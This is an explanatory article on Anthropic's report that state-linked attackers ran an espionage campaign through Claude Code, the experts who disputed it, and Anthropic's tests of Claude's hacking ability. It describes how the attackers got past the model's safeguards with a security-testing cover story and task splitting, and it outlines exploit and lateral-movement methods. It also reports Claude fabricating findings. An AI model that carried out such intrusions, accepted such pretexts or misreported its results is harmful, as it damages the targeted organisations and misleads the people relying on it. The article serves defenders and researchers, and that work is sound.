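# Anthropic's claims about AI-driven cyberattacks and the security researchers who doubted them

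## The November 2025 report and how the attack was run

On 13 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that a hacking group had used its model, Claude, to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its term for actors it has seen misusing AI) and judges that the Chinese state sponsored it. The company published a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter summary under the same title (2025). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the news in *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), noted that hackers had for years used AI for single tasks such as writing phishing emails or scanning the internet for weak systems. In this campaign, by contrast, Anthropic estimates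 that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the company believes this to be the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without much human intervention.

The claim drew attention well outside the security industry. Within two weeks, three Republican chairmen in the House of Representatives asked Anthropic, Google and the security firm Quantum XChange to testify (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Logan Graham of Anthropic appeared at the hearing on 17 December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired it, spoke of an inflection point. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, cited the attack as a reason not to sell advanced Nvidia chips to China. Graham's written testimony contains details missing from the November report.

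### Terms and teams

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. It takes an action, gets the result and picks the next action, with only occasional input from a person. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programming. It works in the terminal, where programmers type commands, so it can operate most of the software on a computer. By default it can read files but needs permission to edit one or run a command, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside survey of such products. If a user switches on automatic approval, Claude Code works through many steps unattended.

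The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an AI model to outside tools. A small program called an MCP server passes the model's instructions to a tool, such as a web browser or a network scanner, and returns the results.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw to break in. Once inside, attackers usually look for credentials (usernames, passwords, digital keys) and use them to move from the first computer to others on the same network, which is called lateral movement. Exfiltration is copying data out of the network.

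Two teams at Anthropic work on hacking, and press coverage sometimes confuses them. The Threat Intelligence team, led by Jacob Klein, investigates real misuse of Claude and wrote the November report. The Frontier Red Team, led by Graham, tests what the models could do by giving them hacking tasks one might give a human. On its blog, Anthropic presents that work as research on what frontier models mean for national security. Test results are evidence of what a model can do under chosen conditions, while misuse cases are evidence of what someone did with it. Anthropic's view of those cases is partial, as it acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude.

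### The earlier "vibe hacking" case

Anthropic compares GTG-1002 with GTG-2002, a criminal it had described three months earlier in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). GTG-2002 used Claude Code for data theft and extortion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions containing preferred methods of attack and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff reach an internal network from outside. It helped extract credentials during live break-ins, disguised hacking tools as Microsoft software and sorted the stolen records. It also read the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. In ransom notes, the criminal demanded between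 $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, in return for not publishing the data.

In November Anthropic described the humans in that case as "very much in the loop", directing operations that began from VPNs they had already compromised. It said GTG-1002's operators stepped in much less often, even though their attack was larger.

The August report fits this contrast poorly. Anthropic wrote in it that Claude Code made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks and which data to take, whereas in the November account humans set the strategy. The August report also called the integration of AI into the attack "unprecedented", a word Anthropic used again for GTG-1002. Both accounts could be right if the criminal typed instructions throughout but left many of the choices to Claude. In that case, the advance was more in how long Claude could run between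 instructions than in who made the decisions. The November attack was "larger scale" in its number of targets, but the August attack may well have had more actual victims.

### The attack framework

GTG-1002's operators began by writing a software framework for the attack. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built this framework and that building it was the hardest part of the system.

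*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that the attackers built their setup around Claude Code, running on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. Separate MCP servers let Claude run commands on remote testing machines and control a web browser, while others handled code analysis, systematic vulnerability testing and exploit confirmation. Most of the tools behind these servers were open-source ones that legitimate testers also use, such as network scanners, password crackers and kits for attacking databases. According to Anthropic, the custom work was in connecting these tools, and the attackers wrote little malware of their own.

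The framework split an attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It tracked each attack's progress, controlled when the next phase began, and used the results of one job to compose the next request. Anthropic's description is unclear about how much of this coordination Claude did. One passage describes Claude as the orchestrator, breaking attacks down into tasks for sub-agents. The next paragraph describes it as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system whose own logic tracked the attack and managed the phases. If the second description is right, a fair amount of what looks like the AI's persistence came from ordinary code that people had written beforehand.

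Splitting the work into separate tasks also helped the attackers get past Claude's safeguards, because each task looked legitimate by itself. They posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that they also spread the work across many accounts and hid where their traffic came from.

### The six phases

People chose the targets, with almost no involvement from Claude. The targets were large technology companies, banks and other financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries. Klein told CyberScoop that an operator entered a target and clicked a button. The framework then ran Claude against several targets at once.

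During reconnaissance, Claude used the browser and scanners to list each target's systems, study how users logged in and look for weak points. It kept separate records for each target. In one of the few attacks that succeeded, Anthropic says, Claude mapped the victim's internal network across several ranges of addresses and identified the valuable systems, including databases and the platforms that schedule automated work. Elsewhere it catalogued hundreds of services. No human guided the search, but Klein told CyberScoop that Claude returned its list of assets and did not go on to penetration testing until a person had reviewed it.

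Anthropic gives a timed example of how Claude found and exploited a vulnerability. Claude scanned a target and found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a company's server send requests for them, including to internal systems they cannot reach. It researched ways to exploit the flaw, wrote its own exploit code and tested whether the code could make the target's server contact a machine the attackers controlled. Claude then wrote up its findings, and a human read them and approved the exploitation. Claude used the exploit to get in, established a foothold and began to list the internal services. The whole process took Claude one to four hours and the human two to ten minutes. Claude had already tested the exploit against the target before the human approved anything, so the approval covered the step from a proven exploit to a break-in.

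**Credentials and lateral movement.** With that permission, Claude queried internal services, extracted authentication certificates from configuration files and tried the credentials it found on databases, internal APIs, software image registries and logging systems. It worked out from the results which credentials gave access to which systems, and with what privileges. The humans reviewed the collected credentials and authorised their use, at least for the most sensitive systems.

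According to Anthropic, Claude acted with the most autonomy during data collection. At one technology company, the operators told Claude to query databases, extract data, find the proprietary information in it and rank it by intelligence value. In the report's second timed example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, worked out its structure, and extracted account details and password hashes (scrambled passwords that attackers can try to crack). It identified the accounts with the highest privileges, created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. This took Claude two to six hours. The human spent five to twenty minutes, and their only listed task was to review the findings and approve the final selection of data to exfiltrate. The report lists no separate approval for creating the hidden account, a serious step in any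 intrusion.

In both examples, the human spent roughly a twentieth as much time as Claude. The figures include the time spent running an attack but not building the framework.

Throughout the campaign, Claude kept structured notes on the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, the techniques it had used and how far the attack had got. An operator could use these files to resume an interrupted attack or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic also believes the group handed lasting access to other teams after the first intrusions had served their purpose, though it does not describe the evidence for this.

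Anthropic says a human made perhaps four to six critical decisions over a whole campaign against one target. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the operator mostly instructed Claude to continue or stop, but that some messages were more like "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

### Thirty targets, a handful of intrusions

Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic's investigators confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions among roughly thirty targets, and The Wall Street Journal reported as many as four. Some of these yielded sensitive information. Anthropic named no victims. It told the newspaper that the attackers had not breached the US government, but would not comment on whether they had tried.

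Several press accounts confused the organizations targeted with those breached. CyberScoop's article opens by reporting that a group used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations". Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025) describes "intrusions against about 30 global organizations", just above a quotation in which Anthropic says that only a small number succeeded. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* correctly reports that about thirty entities were attacked and several were breached.

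Anthropic's summary at first gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is still faster than a person can type commands, but any ordinary automated scanner can match it.

### Invented results

Anthropic reported that Claude was an unreliable hacker that frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported credentials that turned out not to work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported getting into an internal system when it had not. The attackers therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

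It is hard to tell how large an obstacle Claude's hallucinations were, because Anthropic gives no error rate. Its descriptions also differ, with Claude hallucinating "occasionally" in the short summary and "frequently" in Graham's testimony. The need for careful checking seems slightly at odds with the timed examples, in which a human spends between two and twenty minutes on hours of Claude's work. Some errors may have been easy to catch, since a false password fails as soon as someone tries it, but it takes a knowledgeable reader to notice that a document Claude has filed as secret is public.

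### Anthropic's response and the lessons it drew

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. Automated systems flagged suspicious use, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude heavily to analyse the data. When Magaziner asked at the hearing why detection had taken two weeks, Graham cited the attackers' efforts to conceal their activity. Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers, the programs that flag misuse, and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks early. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company also shared technical traces of the attack with partners, including other AI developers.

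Anthropic's main conclusion was that sophisticated attacks have become much easier to mount. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. He also said that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. Guru and colleagues agreed the following June, saying that GTG-1002 stood out for how it chained familiar techniques together through an agent. From this Anthropic concluded that less experienced and poorer groups could now potentially attempt attacks on this scale. The case gives only indirect support for that, because Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group had to build the framework before Claude could do anything. But the framework is software, so others can copy it or write their own.

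The report also addresses why a company should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way. Anthropic answers that defenders need the same abilities. It advised security teams to try AI for detecting threats, finding vulnerabilities in their own systems and responding to incidents, and urged developers to keep investing in safeguards. Before Congress, Graham asked for government testing of models, better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. He argued that the attackers had used an American model because it was the best available, and that Anthropic had been able to see them only because they had used it.

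## The dispute over the report's evidence and the AI's autonomy

Security researchers questioned the report within days of the announcement. Several accepted that AI would help attackers. The researchers mainly complained that outsiders could check almost nothing in Anthropic's account, including the figure of 80 to 90 per cent.

### Missing indicators

Security companies that report on a hacking group usually publish indicators of compromise (IOCs), which are traces defenders can search for in their own records, such as an internet address the attackers used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. They also describe the group's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), meaning how it breaks in, which tools it runs and how it takes data out.

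Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, whose posts appear in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), suspected that the company left them out to avoid being challenged on them. Jeremy Kirk, an analyst at the threat intelligence firm Intel 471, told the Australian magazine Information Age that the report had "none of the traditional components" of such reports and that he wanted to hear from one of the thirty targets. Toby Murray, who researches computer security at the University of Melbourne, also found little in it that defenders could use. A hacking specialist who writes as djnn, quoted at length by the technology news site The Stack, said the report left out which tools the attackers used, what they took, who was at risk and how a response team would recognise an AI agent on its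 network.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators of compromise (IOCs) privately, and Graham told Congress that the company has agreements with its partners to do this. Sharing them privately can protect victims and avoid showing the attackers how they were detected, but everyone outside those agreements has to rely on the company's account. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer.

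Beaumont also argued that the campaign should make no practical difference to defenders, because existing detection systems probably recognise the open-source tools involved. If he is right, the missing IOCs would have added little to companies' defences but been more useful as evidence. A company that found one of the attackers' addresses in its logs for September 2025 could have confirmed that an attack took place, and might have been able to tell how far it got. Its logs would still not show whether a person or Claude had chosen the attackers' actions, because only Anthropic has the records of what the operators typed and what Claude did in response.

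The report did better on TTPs, although it described them in general terms. One of djnn's complaints was that Anthropic had not mapped the attack to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques run by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE has since added the campaign as entry C0062, which lists more than two dozen techniques. The entry is weak as independent confirmation, because MITRE cites the same single source for every technique and its descriptions follow Anthropic's report closely, even listing the attackers' tools in the same order. The descriptions contain no victim, address or named hacking tool that Anthropic had not already given.

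Some details in MITRE's entry go beyond Anthropic's report. MITRE classifies the attackers' testing machines as compromised servers, but Anthropic said only that the group ran commands on dedicated testing systems, which it could have rented. MITRE also describes data leaving "over Claude", but Anthropic did not say how the stolen data left. The entry usefully describes the attack in common terms, but MITRE was interpreting Anthropic's account and added no new evidence.

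Five weeks before Anthropic's report, the security firm Volexity published one with stronger evidence. Its report of 8 October 2025 described a China-aligned group, UTA0388, that Volexity believed was using AI to write phishing emails and help build malware. The Stack points out that Volexity included both IOCs and TTPs. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from outside, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, the clues included invented institutions, single emails that mixed English, Mandarin and German, and malware archives padded with pornographic videos and Buddhist chants. Volexity acknowledged that none of these clues was conclusive on its own.

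In the same month, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reported that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with UTA0388. In at least one case, the email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Code that the users developed with ChatGPT resembled the group's known malware. Volexity saw the attacks and OpenAI saw the use of the model, and their reports overlapped on details that each company could check. For GTG-1002, there was only the AI developer's report. However, the better-documented case was also much less dramatic, since OpenAI found that UTA0388 had gained only small improvements in efficiency.

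### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. In its full report, it wrote that the tempo "proves" Claude was working autonomously and not just assisting someone interactively. It added that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which it took as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen material and not writing explanations for a human reader.

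These are reasonable grounds for thinking that nobody was typing each command, but weaker grounds for estimating what percentage of the work the AI did. Anthropic's corrected figure for the peak was thousands of requests, often several per second. At three per second, five thousand requests take less than half an hour, so a peak of that size is little evidence about the rest of a campaign that ran for days. Several instances of Claude working on different targets at once could easily reach such a rate. The imbalance between input and output is also ambiguous. A model that reads a large database and writes a one-page summary for its operator would produce the same pattern, and Claude did write such summaries.

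It is also unclear what the percentage measures. The full report applies it to "all tactical work" but gives the human share as 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort", which should include strategy and preparation. In its shorter summary, Anthropic says that AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign". Graham described the figure to the House Committee on Homeland Security both as the share of the campaign's tasks that Claude automated and as the share of the work that had previously required humans. These measures could produce very different percentages. For example, one decision to break into a ministry would be a tiny share of the tasks in a campaign that also included ten thousand port scans, but most people would not call it a negligible part of the work.

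The report's two timed examples give another estimate of the human share of the work. In the first, the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. In the second, the human spent five to twenty minutes reviewing two to six hours of it. Pairing the shortest human time with Claude's longest, and the longest with Claude's shortest, gives a human share of roughly 1 to 14 per cent in both examples. If longer jobs got longer reviews, the share was about 3 to 5 per cent. That is well below Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20 per cent, so Anthropic must have counted human work that the examples leave out, or measured something other than time.

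Neither example includes the time spent building the attack framework. *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025) repeats Klein's description of that work as "human intensive," but Anthropic has not said how long it took. The table below uses invented building times to show how much the omission matters. It assumes that every target went through both stages. Adding the midpoints of the two examples gives six and a half hours of Claude's time and about eighteen minutes of a person's time per target.

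| Assumed time to build the framework | Assumed number of targets | Human share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 30 | about 5% |
| 40 hours | 30 | about 20% |
| 400 hours | 30 | about 68% |
| 400 hours | 300 | about 20% |

Four hundred hours is ten weeks' work for one person, which seems reasonable for a system of this kind. On that assumption, people put in most of the hours in September 2025, even though they spent very little time on each attack. However, the last row supports Anthropic's case, because the attackers only had to build the framework once and the human share falls with each further target. An hour of Claude's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, since a human team would probably have needed far longer than six and a half hours to do the same work.

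Klein tried to capture this by estimating that the operation would otherwise have taken about ten people. That estimate may not be independent of the 80 to 90 per cent figure, though. If one operator with Claude replaces a team of ten, Claude has done about nine tenths of the work, and Graham offered the percentage as an example of what he meant by the ten-person team. Anthropic has not described any comparison in which people attempted the same tasks without Claude.

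Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, said he would want to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. He found it hard to believe that attackers could make a model cooperate so well when everyone else had to put up with refusals and nonsense. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is a share of the work, not a success rate, and Anthropic itself said that Claude often overstated its results, which answers part of his doubt. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked questions that are harder to answer: which tasks AI had really speeded up compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in and how reliable the output was.

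Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about how to describe the attacks. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described a "hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions, and thought existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University considered the account plausible in many details but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but was alarmed by their orchestration, because the AI was now largely running the sequence with people helping it.

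Some of this disagreement comes from claims that Anthropic did not make. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that the company had found the first documented case of a "fully automated" cyberattack. Anthropic had written of an attack without *substantial* human intervention, and had named Claude's invented results as an obstacle to full autonomy. It said that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, including whether to break in, whether to use stolen credentials and what to take. Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, calls these management decisions and says that Claude did the "hands on keyboard" work. This seems the fairest description. It also explains why Mitrokotsa and Wilkes could read the same report so differently, since the humans could be in charge of a campaign while doing little of the labour.

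Mitrokotsa's point about scripts is the more serious challenge. A conventional script can scan a network, try a list of passwords and move on to the next stage when something works, but it normally cannot read an unfamiliar system's responses, research a flaw and write an exploit for it, as Anthropic says Claude did. If that example is typical, the campaign went beyond ordinary automation. But Anthropic published neither the exploit nor the exchange that produced it, and one example does not show how often Claude did this without help.

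### Familiar tools and few successes

Some critics were willing to accept Anthropic's account but did not think it mattered much. Jonathan Allon of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Information Age that the incident was a "bog standard attack" of a type his colleagues see every day. Daniel Card, another security researcher, remarked in The Stack that many organisations cannot get their staff to stop using bad passwords, and that attackers already wreck those organisations with simple scripts. Anthropic's account partly supports these critics, because it describes only a handful of intrusions and no fundamentally new techniques.

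Uren was surprised by the amount of scepticism. He argues that it doesn't matter that the hacking tools were familiar, because the innovation was in the framework. To him, the campaign looks more like a research project on how to use AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation, and he would expect such a project to use open-source tools. His reading is speculative, but it would explain some odd features of the case, such as a well-resourced group using noisy tools against well-defended companies.

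The low success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how a human team would have fared against the same targets. If the attackers got into four of thirty, they succeeded about 13 per cent of the time. A team that spends weeks on each target would lose a great deal of work to 26 failures. In Anthropic's first timed example, a person spends at most ten minutes before Claude breaks in, so thirty such reviews would take at most five hours. The attackers spent longer than that, because someone also had to check Claude's claims, but they probably lost much less time to failures than a conventional group would have.

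Uren thinks the AI's unreliability favours some attackers over others. Ransomware gangs and states that steal intellectual property on a large scale can tolerate an AI that spoils the occasional attack, because they have plenty of other targets, but an agency that needs access to one well-protected leader cannot. He therefore expects China and North Korea to adopt such methods sooner than Western intelligence services, which are more selective and more worried about being caught.

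Kirk criticised the report but agreed that automation and AI would let attackers work at greater scale and make defence harder. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter who testified alongside Graham, told the committee that the methods may not have been new but that the orchestration was a "critical development". He expected smaller organisations to suffer most, since hospitals, schools and small firms often rely on slow, manual processes and could now face attacks once reserved for important targets. Beaumont's argument still partly holds, because organisations that detect common tools quickly should be able to detect them when an AI is running them. That may explain many of the 26 failures, though Anthropic has not given the reasons for them.

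### Naming China

In its announcement, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but it did not explain why there or in the full report. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, noted the omission. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the evidence that same month and said there was more he could not disclose. In his written testimony in December, Graham gave three reasons. He said the attackers had reached Claude through a sophisticated network that hid their location, and Anthropic found technical evidence in that network. Their targets matched the known interests of the Chinese Communist Party. They also kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

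The working hours are probably the weakest part of the evidence. Several other countries share China's time zone, and a careful impostor could keep Chinese office hours. The holidays would narrow the possibilities, but they are hard to fit to the published dates, which run from about the start of September to its last week. China's long autumn holiday began on 1 October. The pattern may therefore come from other activity by the same people, which Anthropic has not described. The hidden network could be much better evidence, because investigators can sometimes link such infrastructure to earlier attacks, but outsiders have not seen it.

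MITRE is slightly more cautious than Anthropic and refers to a "likely China nexus" actor. Anthropic (2026) had outside support for a later attribution. In September 2026 it attributed an operation to a Russian state-linked actor and said this was consistent with public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard.

The Chinese government rejected the accusation the day after the announcement. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), a transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records Lin saying that he was not familiar with the specifics, then calling such accusations groundless and saying that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. This was a stock reply to a question that wrongly described the campaign as an attack on Anthropic itself, so it is poor evidence either way. Anthropic's report did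 not, however, give any grounds for naming China.

The AI security researcher Tiffany Saade found it puzzling that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model on servers where that company can watch them. The Grugq, a well-known security commentator, asked in The Stack why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Graham answered that Claude was the best model available. The choice was also less unusual than it sounds, since OpenAI, in its account of UTA0388, describes people with apparent Chinese state interests using ChatGPT while looking into the Chinese model DeepSeek for further automation.

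The risk of being monitored was still real, and some attackers later found a way around it. In *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, Morris relays a warning from Google that China-linked hackers were installing open models on cloud networks they had broken into, where no AI company could monitor them. GTG-1002 may have decided in 2025 that a better model was worth the risk of being monitored.

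### The charge of regulatory capture

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the harshest attack on Anthropic's motives. After the announcement, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote on X that AI would "destroy us" unless Congress made regulating it a national priority. LeCun replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating Murphy. He was accusing Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten politicians into rules that would eliminate open models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete with Claude.

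The Stack describes an earlier dispute that helps to explain the hostile reception. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, claimed in a post that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that Opus appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix for it. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

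Anthropic does have an interest in its conclusions. It sells AI to security companies, so it gains if defenders take its advice to use more AI, and the chip export limits Graham requested would hold back Chinese competitors. But his other requests to Congress do not fit LeCun's charge very well. He recommended transparency rules that he called "light-touch" and did not ask for a ban on open models. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing models openly.

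Anthropic also admitted in the report that spies had fooled Claude with a cover story and used it against about thirty organisations before the company stopped them, and that Claude had given the spies false results. A company inventing a story to impress customers would probably have left some of that out. Anthropic's motives are a better reason to doubt the claims that make Claude look capable, especially that it did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, than to doubt that the attacks happened.

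## Anthropic's tests of Claude's hacking skills and outside checks on them

Some of the distrust of Anthropic dates from March 2024, when Jason Clinton claimed that Claude 3 Opus could find complex vulnerabilities. His example was a Linux flaw that Google researchers had described only after the model's training data ended. He said he had only asked Opus to play a cyberdefence assistant and look for one class of flaw. Sean Heelan, who has an Oxford doctorate in automatic exploit generation, gave Opus the two source files needed to find the flaw. Opus missed it and reported another problem that did not exist, because the code already had the locks it needed, according to The Stack. Clinton replied that the model needed better prompting and found the flaw about half the time. Heelan answered that it was not finding the flaw at all, even in the chat Clinton had shared. Alex Matrosov, who runs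 the firmware security firm Binarly, agreed with Heelan, though he thought Claude 3 was the best model so far for analysing code.

Heelan could check the claim within three days because the model, the code and the flaw were all public. Controlled tests have the advantage over case reports that other people can repeat them, the tester often knows the right answer, and failures are counted along with successes. Nobody can rerun the attacks of September 2025. But tests also leave out much of a real attack. Testers usually pick targets they know to be vulnerable, nobody is defending the network, and the testers learn little about how much skill an attacker would need.

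### Simulated networks and the claim of doubling

In June 2025 Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published tests of six language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. To succeed, a model had to get in, move between machines and copy data out. Without special tools, the models' best result was a single stolen file. The researchers then gave them Incalmo, a toolkit that translates a model's plan of attack into exact commands. With it, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. The attacks relied on known vulnerabilities, the networks had no active defences, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind.

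Anthropic also entered Claude in hacking competitions designed mainly for humans. According to Anthropic, Claude often finished in the top quarter but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest problems.

When Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 case, it wrote that "systematic evaluations" had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), which Anthropic had published six weeks earlier, describes the tests behind this claim. The company used 37 problems from Cybench, a set drawn from "capture the flag" contests, in which competitors prove they have broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. With ten attempts at each problem, the new Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 per cent (about 28 problems), against 35.9 per cent (about 13) for Sonnet 3.7, released about seven months earlier, in February. This is a large improvement, but it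 was measured on one set of puzzles, which covers less than the term "cyber capabilities" implies.

Anthropic also used CyberGym, a benchmark of real open-source projects. Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in 5 per cent of the projects with one try at each, and in just over 33 per cent with thirty tries. If each try had an independent 5 per cent chance of success in every project, thirty tries would have found flaws in about 79 per cent of them (1 − 0.95³⁰), so repetition seems to have helped a lot with some projects and little with others. Repetition is also easier in a test than in a real attack. In a test, a retrieved flag or a crashed program confirms success automatically, whereas GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's claims themselves, and each failed attempt on a live network gives defenders another chance to notice. Anthropic acknowledged that real problems were consistently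 harder than its tests, and that many of Claude's skills did not yet match those of professionals.

By January 2026, Claude could sometimes attack simulated networks successfully without a special toolkit. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted at length Anthropic's report that Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded on a minority of the networks using standard open-source tools. One network imitated that of the credit agency Equifax, which suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Claude stole all the simulated personal data using only a command line and the standard tools of Kali Linux. It did so in two of five trials, according to a passage from Anthropic's post that a reader copied into the comments.

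Schneier (2026) wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* that models were improving faster than he had expected. An anonymous reader objected that novices with ready-made scripts can already look up a known flaw and exploit it. The objection has some force, because Claude immediately recognised the Equifax flaw, one of the most widely discussed of the past decade. The test is better evidence that Claude can carry out a many-step attack than that it can find a way into an unfamiliar system.

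### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found hundreds of previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which it could not have memorised. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes one in Ghostscript, a program for processing documents. Fuzzing (feeding a program random input to make it fail) and manual analysis had found nothing. Claude then read the project's history of code changes, found a flaw and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere. A reader signing as Max, commenting on Schneier's discussion of the work in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026), complained that Anthropic had described only three of the hundreds of flaws. He thought one of the three, in the smart-card software OpenSC, might not be exploitable.

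Later cases were easier for outsiders to check. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Code to find five vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One had been in the kernel's file-sharing code since 2003 and now has a patch, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026). Anthropic also reported 112 bugs to the makers of the Firefox browser and says all of them proved real.

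Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic asked it to write exploits for the Firefox flaws, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic called the successful exploits "crude" and said they worked only because its test environment lacked some of the browser's defences. The most important of these is the sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do after taking over part of the browser.

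How well a model writes exploits depends heavily on the target. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports on tests of 50 models by the security company Forescout. In 2025, 93 per cent of models failed its exploit-writing tasks, but in 2026 half succeeded unaided. Forescout ranked Opus 4.6 among the two best, although the same model had a success rate close to zero at writing exploits in Anthropic's own tests.

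### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. It gave access to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rerun of the Firefox experiment produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws, and the test again left out the sandbox, so the exploits would not necessarily give an attacker access to an ordinary user's computer. The increase still suggests that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them had narrowed sharply in about a month.

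The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked Claude Code, running Mythos Preview, to find a new vulnerability. Claude first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies then each examined a different file, ran the program to test for suspected flaws and wrote reports, which another copy screened for importance. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine.

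The most serious public example is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Its file-sharing server accepts up to 400 bytes of data but copies them into a space with room for only 96, so an attacker can overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory. A common safeguard would have detected this, but the compiler had applied it only to functions that handle text, and the function with the flaw stored its data as integers. Claude's attack code was more than 1,000 bytes long and only 200 would fit in one request, so Claude split the attack into six. The first five requests placed data in memory, and the sixth added the attacker's key to the list that grants full control of the server. According to Carlini and colleagues, no human helped after the initial request. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-4747, so other researchers can examine it. An outside company had already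 shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaw with human guidance.

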